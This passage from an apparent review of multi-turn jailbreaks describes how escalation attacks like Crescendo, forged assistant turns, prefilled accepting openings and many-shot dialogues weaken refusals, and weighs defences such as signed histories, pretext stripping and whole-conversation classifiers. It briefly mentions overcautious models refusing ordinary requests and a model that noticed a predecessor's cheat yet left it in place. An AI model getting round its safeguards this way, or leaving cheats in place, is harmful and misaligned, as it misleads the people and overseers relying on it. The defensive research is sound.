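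Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had changed the models' predictions mainly for the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow alignment. A base model without safety training became much safer when its reply began with the stock words of a refusal. A safety-trained model often went on to finish a harmful answer when someone had prefilled its reply with an accepting opening.

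An escalation would exploit this weakness if the history made the model more likely to begin its reply by accepting, since little would then stop the rest of the answer. But shallow alignment alone doesn't explain why the fifth request should succeed where the first would have failed. Because the model can refuse at the start of each new reply, something else must weaken the refusal signal there, perhaps a series of earlier replies that began with "Sure" or a last request without warning signs. In the STAR experiments, nearly all of the fall along the refusal direction came with the first turn, too early for a series of acceptances to have caused it.

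Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited in Jordan's review of the field, later found that models encode refusal separately from their assessment of whether a request is harmful, which complicates the picture of a single signal. The review also cites evidence that phrasing can change whether a model refuses, even when the content stays the same. Researchers could use the separation between the two signals to tell two of the explanations apart on open models. If the model complies because the last request lacks warning signs, both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal should be low. If it complies because the conversation has weakened only the refusal, the harmfulness signal should still be high. The Microsoft probes point towards the first explanation, but they classified the words of the reply, not the request.

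Reasoning models also fit this explanation less well, because their first tokens belong to a chain of thought and the visible reply comes later. The three models in the study by Meincke and colleagues all reasoned before answering. They sometimes identified an attempt at persuasion in their reasoning, yet all three complied more often when it was used. If compliance in such models depends on an opening, it may be the opening of the reasoning.

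An experiment on an open model could test the explanation directly. Researchers would prefill the final reply with the same neutral opening, once with the whole conversation in place and once with the earlier replies removed. If the earlier replies affect compliance only through the first words of the final reply, the compliance rates should be nearly the same. If a gap remains, the earlier replies also influence what the model writes after its opening.

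### Predictions and results

The results in the last row of the table come from experiments that used different models, requests and measures, and the results on relabelling, masking and rewording come from older models and a handful of conversations. The explanation that warning signs are missing comes closest to matching the row, but it does not account for Meincke and colleagues' persuasion study. The table omits that study because what the model accepted earlier was related to the later request. The consistency explanation fits worst, unless the models still recognised the relabelled replies as their own from the style.

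| Explanation | Replies moved into the user's turn | Replies masked | Unrelated harmless acceptance added | Last request reworded to name the harmful thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compliance falls, because the yes is no longer the model's own | Falls | Rises a little | Changes little |
| Pattern continuation | Changes little if the question-and-answer layout survives | Falls | Rises, or stays level if the pattern covers only harmless requests | Changes little |
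| Character | Falls, unless the style still marks the text as the assistant's | Falls | Stays level or falls | Changes little |
| Missing warning signs | Stays level | Falls where the request points to the replies, because its meaning is lost | Stays level | Falls sharply |
| Weak refusal after the opening | Stays level if the opening words are as likely as before | Falls only if the opening words change | Rises if it makes an accepting opening more likely | Falls if the new wording strengthens the refusal signal |
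| **Result** | Activations nearly identical; four of five conversations still succeeded | Final reply registered as more harmful in some conversations, with little change in others | In Jordan's study, lower on all nine models for one set of requests, and level or slightly higher for another; in the study by Yang and colleagues, higher than after refusals, with no direct request for comparison | Probability of an accepting first word fell from 99.9 per cent to under 1 per cent |

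## What can developers do about the assistant side of the history?

A developer can keep forged replies out of a conversation by checking where each assistant message came from. That check doesn't stop Crescendo, because the target model itself wrote the replies that Crescendo builds on. To defend against attacks that use real replies, the developer has to change how the model, or a filter around it, judges the conversation.

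### Storing the history or signing it

Russinovich and Salem found that forged histories worked on nearly every model they tried, and they proposed two remedies. The provider can store the conversation on its own servers, so that the client sends only the newest message, or it can sign the history and let the client keep storing and sending it. They consider signing easier to scale because storing every user's chats is expensive.

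In one simple form of signing, the provider computes a tag after *n* exchanges,

*t*ₙ = MAC(*k*; *u*₁, *a*₁, … *u*ₙ, *a*ₙ),

where MAC is a function that turns the text and a secret key *k* into a short string. The client returns the tag with the history, and the provider computes it again. If anyone has altered a word, the two tags differ, and nobody without *k* can make a new one that matches.

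Neither remedy stops Crescendo from deleting refused questions, because the shortened history is a true record of an earlier point in the conversation, and the provider issued a valid tag for it then. Stored histories have the same gap if they allow branching, and OpenAI lets developers fork a new thread from an earlier response. Banning branches would remove the edit button that ordinary users rely on. But storage gives the provider a record of the refused questions, which are no longer in the model's context, so a monitor could flag a conversation with ten refused branches.

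For open models, Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model, so that it rejects any history without a valid signature. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, so this would probably stop only casual users.

The large providers have adopted parts of this, mostly for other reasons.

| Provider | What the provider stores by default | Can the client still supply assistant turns? |
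|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Responses for 30 days; conversation objects with no such limit | Yes |
| Google | Interactions for 55 days on the paid tier, one day on the free tier | Yes, by sending the full history with each request |
| Anthropic (Messages API) | The client resends the conversation each time | Yes, though newer models restrict how reasoning travels with an edited history |

Google's *Interactions overview* presents stored history as a way to simplify long conversations and reuse cached text, and developers can turn storage off. Optional storage cannot stop forgery, because a forger will choose the route that accepts a transcript supplied by the client.

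### Anthropic's signed reasoning

Anthropic has come closest to a signed history. Claude's reasoning reaches the developer as a signed, encrypted block. When the developer sends the block back, the service checks that the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block are unchanged, and by default it returns an error if any of them has changed. Anthropic introduced this check on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

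According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, the check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The article gives distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's output, as the main reason for the check. People had been able to make Claude print reasoning that Anthropic keeps encrypted by editing the text before a reasoning block. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds that the check prevents anyone from replaying reasoning under different, possibly adversarial, instructions.

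The signature protects the reasoning but doesn't prevent edits to the visible conversation. If a developer drops the reasoning blocks, the request goes through with whatever assistant text it contains. Honest developers also drop these blocks, so their absence isn't a sign of forgery. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, says returning the blocks is strictly necessary only when the model uses tools. Crescendo's deletions should also pass, because cutting the end off a conversation doesn't change anything before the remaining blocks.

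The check also causes problems for developers with no bad intentions. Some programs put the current time into the system prompt at every request, remove old reminders, or summarise early turns to save space. All of these edits invalidate later reasoning. Anthropic offers replacements for most of them, and warns that dropping reasoning blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes. Researchers who swap one earlier reply for another on these models also lose the reasoning that followed it, so a comparison between real and forged replies changes two things at once.

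A complete ban on forged assistant turns may achieve little. In 3R-Bench, two forged acceptances raised compliance by only 5.75 points. The many-shot attack depends far more on invented exchanges, but Anil and colleagues found that it worked at least as well when they swapped the role labels. On the 2023 models they tested, an attacker who couldn't forge assistant turns could probably have written the whole dialogue into a user message instead.

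### The withdrawal of prefilling

Prefilling is more direct than forging an earlier turn because it supplies the opening of the model's response, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect.

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, which its *Prefill Claude's response* called a "powerful technique" for controlling the output format and skipping preambles, though it did not work with extended thinking. Its *Prompting best practices* now states that the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models return an error if the last message is a partial assistant reply. Of the models the guide lists as current, only Claude Haiku 4.5 predates the change.

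Anthropic says it removed prefilling because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most of it unnecessary. Developers had also used prefilling to get past needless refusals, and Anthropic now advises them to prompt clearly instead, because Claude refuses more appropriately than before. The removal therefore takes the same tool from attackers and from developers with an overcautious model.

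Developers can still include complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation. To resume an interrupted reply, Anthropic suggests quoting its last words in a user message and asking the model to continue. The model then begins a new reply and can refuse from the first word, which it could not do when its reply was prefilled. The quoted words may still have some influence on the reply, since Ye and colleagues found that text in an assistant's style registers as the assistant's even inside a user message.

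A Crescendo attacker does not need to forge assistant replies or write the start of the model's final answer. The model wrote every earlier reply in the history, and each is correctly labeled.

### Judging the last request without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo's pretext stripping applies to real conversations. It removes the history from the safety check's input but not from the input of the model that answers, so the user loses no context unless the check blocks the request.

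Their published rates limit what the check could achieve. Suppose it blocks a final prompt exactly when the model refused that prompt on its own. An attack then succeeds only if the prompt works both with and without the history. If *w* and *s* are the two success rates in per cent, the percentage of attacks that still succeed lies between max(0, *w* + *s* − 100) and min(*w*, *s*).

| Model | Illegal activities, full history (%) | Still succeeding after the check (%) | Offensive content, full history (%) | Still succeeding after the check (%) |
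|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5 | 0 to 0.7 | 97.4 | 85.4 to 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 0 to 27.4 | 66.0 | 39.8 to 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 43.9 | 0 to 28.9 | 84.6 | 63.4 to 78.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1 | 0 to 11.6 | 68.2 | 47.0 to 68.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4 | 0 to 11.8 | 80.8 | 52.0 to 71.2 |

For illegal activities, the check might remove nearly all the successes, but only about a third on GPT-5. For offensive content, it would leave most of the successes on all five models, because these prompts already worked alone, at least by the judge's loose rules. A separate safety model stricter than the chat model would do better, but would refuse more people who meant no harm.

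In ordinary conversation, a check that doesn't include earlier messages could refuse harmless requests or miss harmful ones. About a third of users' later messages in Huang and colleagues' sample only pointed back to something earlier, which gives the check nothing to judge. And if a user asking about a security flaw explained three messages earlier that the website is her own, the check wouldn't take that into account.

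A better version would first use the history to rewrite the last message so that it stands alone, and then judge the rewritten request. "Whom does that leave?" becomes "Who stole the spoon?", and the assistant's rule about endings clearly applies. Crescendo's swearing experiment suggests that this could work, because the model was likely to refuse a request that named the word, despite the history. However, the model that does the rewriting has to read the conversation, so a misleading conversation might mislead it too. The rewritten request should also keep any facts that make it legitimate, but an attacker can invent those.

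### Training on whole conversations

Kumarappan and Mujoo also suggest adversarial training, in which the developer fine-tunes a model on escalating conversations. Training on single exchanges may not be enough, since Crescendo still jailbroke the model hardened with circuit breakers, which had been trained that way.

If every long conversation in the training set ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse whenever a conversation is long or its questions grow more specific, as they do in any good tutorial. The set therefore also needs long, ordinary conversations whose questions grow more specific and that end in a full answer. 3R-Bench hints at this problem, since models there complied less with benign questions too after cooperative dialogues, although the last request had also changed.

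Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, warns that, in Anthropic's experience, training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. This suggests that a model trained to back away from escalating conversations might come to treat follow-up questions in general as suspicious. A developer could test for this by measuring refusals in long, harmless conversations before and after training.

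In recovery training, developers train the model on replies that begin by accepting a harmful request and then decline it. This addresses the weakness of shallow alignment and should help against prefilling where a service still allows it. Developers can also apply the method across turns, using conversations in which the assistant has already said too much and declines to continue in its next reply.

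Models don't reliably correct earlier bad behavior by themselves. In the takeover tests by Wu and colleagues, a new model often pointed out that its predecessor had cheated but left the cheat in place. In a careful escalation, though, the early replies are harmless, and the model may have nothing to take back until it gives the answer the user was after. Recovery training would then give the model a second chance partway through that answer.

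### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

The long conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied suggest that filters reading only the user's messages become less effective as an escalation goes on. A filter therefore has to read the model's replies too. Because a reply on its own can be as uninformative as "the niece", the filter also has to read the surrounding conversation.

This takes more computing. If each exchange has *L* tokens and the filter rereads everything after every reply, then over *n* exchanges it processes

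*L* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. For ten exchanges that is 55*L*, against 10*L* for a filter that reads each exchange once. For 51 exchanges, about the length of the longest conversations in that study, it is 26 times as much. Caching the earlier text brings the cost down.

False alarms are harder to avoid, because escalation jailbreaks are presumably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 is an escalation attack, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of ordinary conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 attacks and flag about 5,000 ordinary conversations, so fewer than two flags in a hundred would be right. Blocking every flagged conversation would deny help to too many ordinary users. Sending flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate judge would deny help to far fewer.

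Salmani and Lewis also warn that an adversarial conversation may sway the classifier that reads it. Running the filter on the reply alone and again on the reply with its history would expose some of these cases, since a large gap between the two scores is a reason to look closer. The filter also needs an accurate history. If the client supplies it, an attacker can cut out the refusals before the filter reads it. History held by the provider is more useful for this filter than as a defence against forged replies. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 unless it expressly authorises otherwise, and the retained data could give such a filter the refused branches.

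### Do earlier replies carry authority?

Developers also publish rules about how much weight a model should give to messages from different sources. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version tells the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe completion (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives the order of authority as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The gpt-oss ranking places assistant messages below user messages.

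Under these rules, a user is not entitled to an answer just because the model answered an earlier request. The exceptions depend on what the user is now requesting. A model that followed the rules perfectly would judge the fifth request in an escalation by its category, regardless of which earlier requests it had granted.

Anthropic names three principals whose interests and instructions Claude weighs: Anthropic, the operators who build on its service, and users. Claude's own earlier replies come from none of them. Anthropic also says Claude must remain committed to being broadly safe despite ethical mistakes and attempts to persuade it that harmful behaviour is justified. It generally prefers judgement to rules, but it acknowledges that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate and keeps a short list of absolute limits. Escalation is less effective against an absolute limit because earlier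 concessions can't change the result, whereas under judgement each small step can look reasonable compared with the last.

A model that gives its past replies no authority can still continue their pattern, because those replies seldom influence it as instructions. To change that, the developer has to train the model not to continue the pattern and then measure whether the training worked.

### Keeping the facts without the permission

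One target for such training is that an earlier yes or no should make no difference to a request whose merits are unchanged:

P(comply | *u*, yes, *q*) = P(comply | *u*, no, *q*).

On the ambiguous questions in 3R-Bench, the compliance rates for the two sides were 81.0 and 57.8 per cent. A model could close this gap by refusing everything, so developers also have to check that the shared rate is near 100 per cent for benign questions and low for dangerous ones.

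Ignoring earlier replies altogether would also close this gap, but the assistant could then contradict itself. If the bookshop assistant has told the customer that the cook was at her sister's, it shouldn't put the cook in the kitchen ten minutes later. However, a model that defers to its earlier replies can carry an old mistake into a new answer, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Refusals persist in the same way. If the assistant refuses to tell a bookseller the ending and she then explains that she needs it for the shop's staff guide, it should make a fresh decision.

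The equation shouldn't always hold, because earlier replies sometimes change whether the model should answer. Once the assistant has given two of the three alibis, the third identifies the thief, which it would not have done on its own. Earlier replies then serve as a record of what the user already knows. A model that used them this way would become more careful as the pieces added up, instead of treating them as permission and becoming less careful. Deleting the earlier replies is the simplest defence, but it removes this record along with the precedent.

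A model that changes course should also tell the user. Anthropic intends Claude to be honest, and if the bookshop assistant changed course silently, the customer wouldn't know which of its answers to believe. It could tell her that it has already said more about the alibis than it should have, that what it said was accurate, and that it won't go further.
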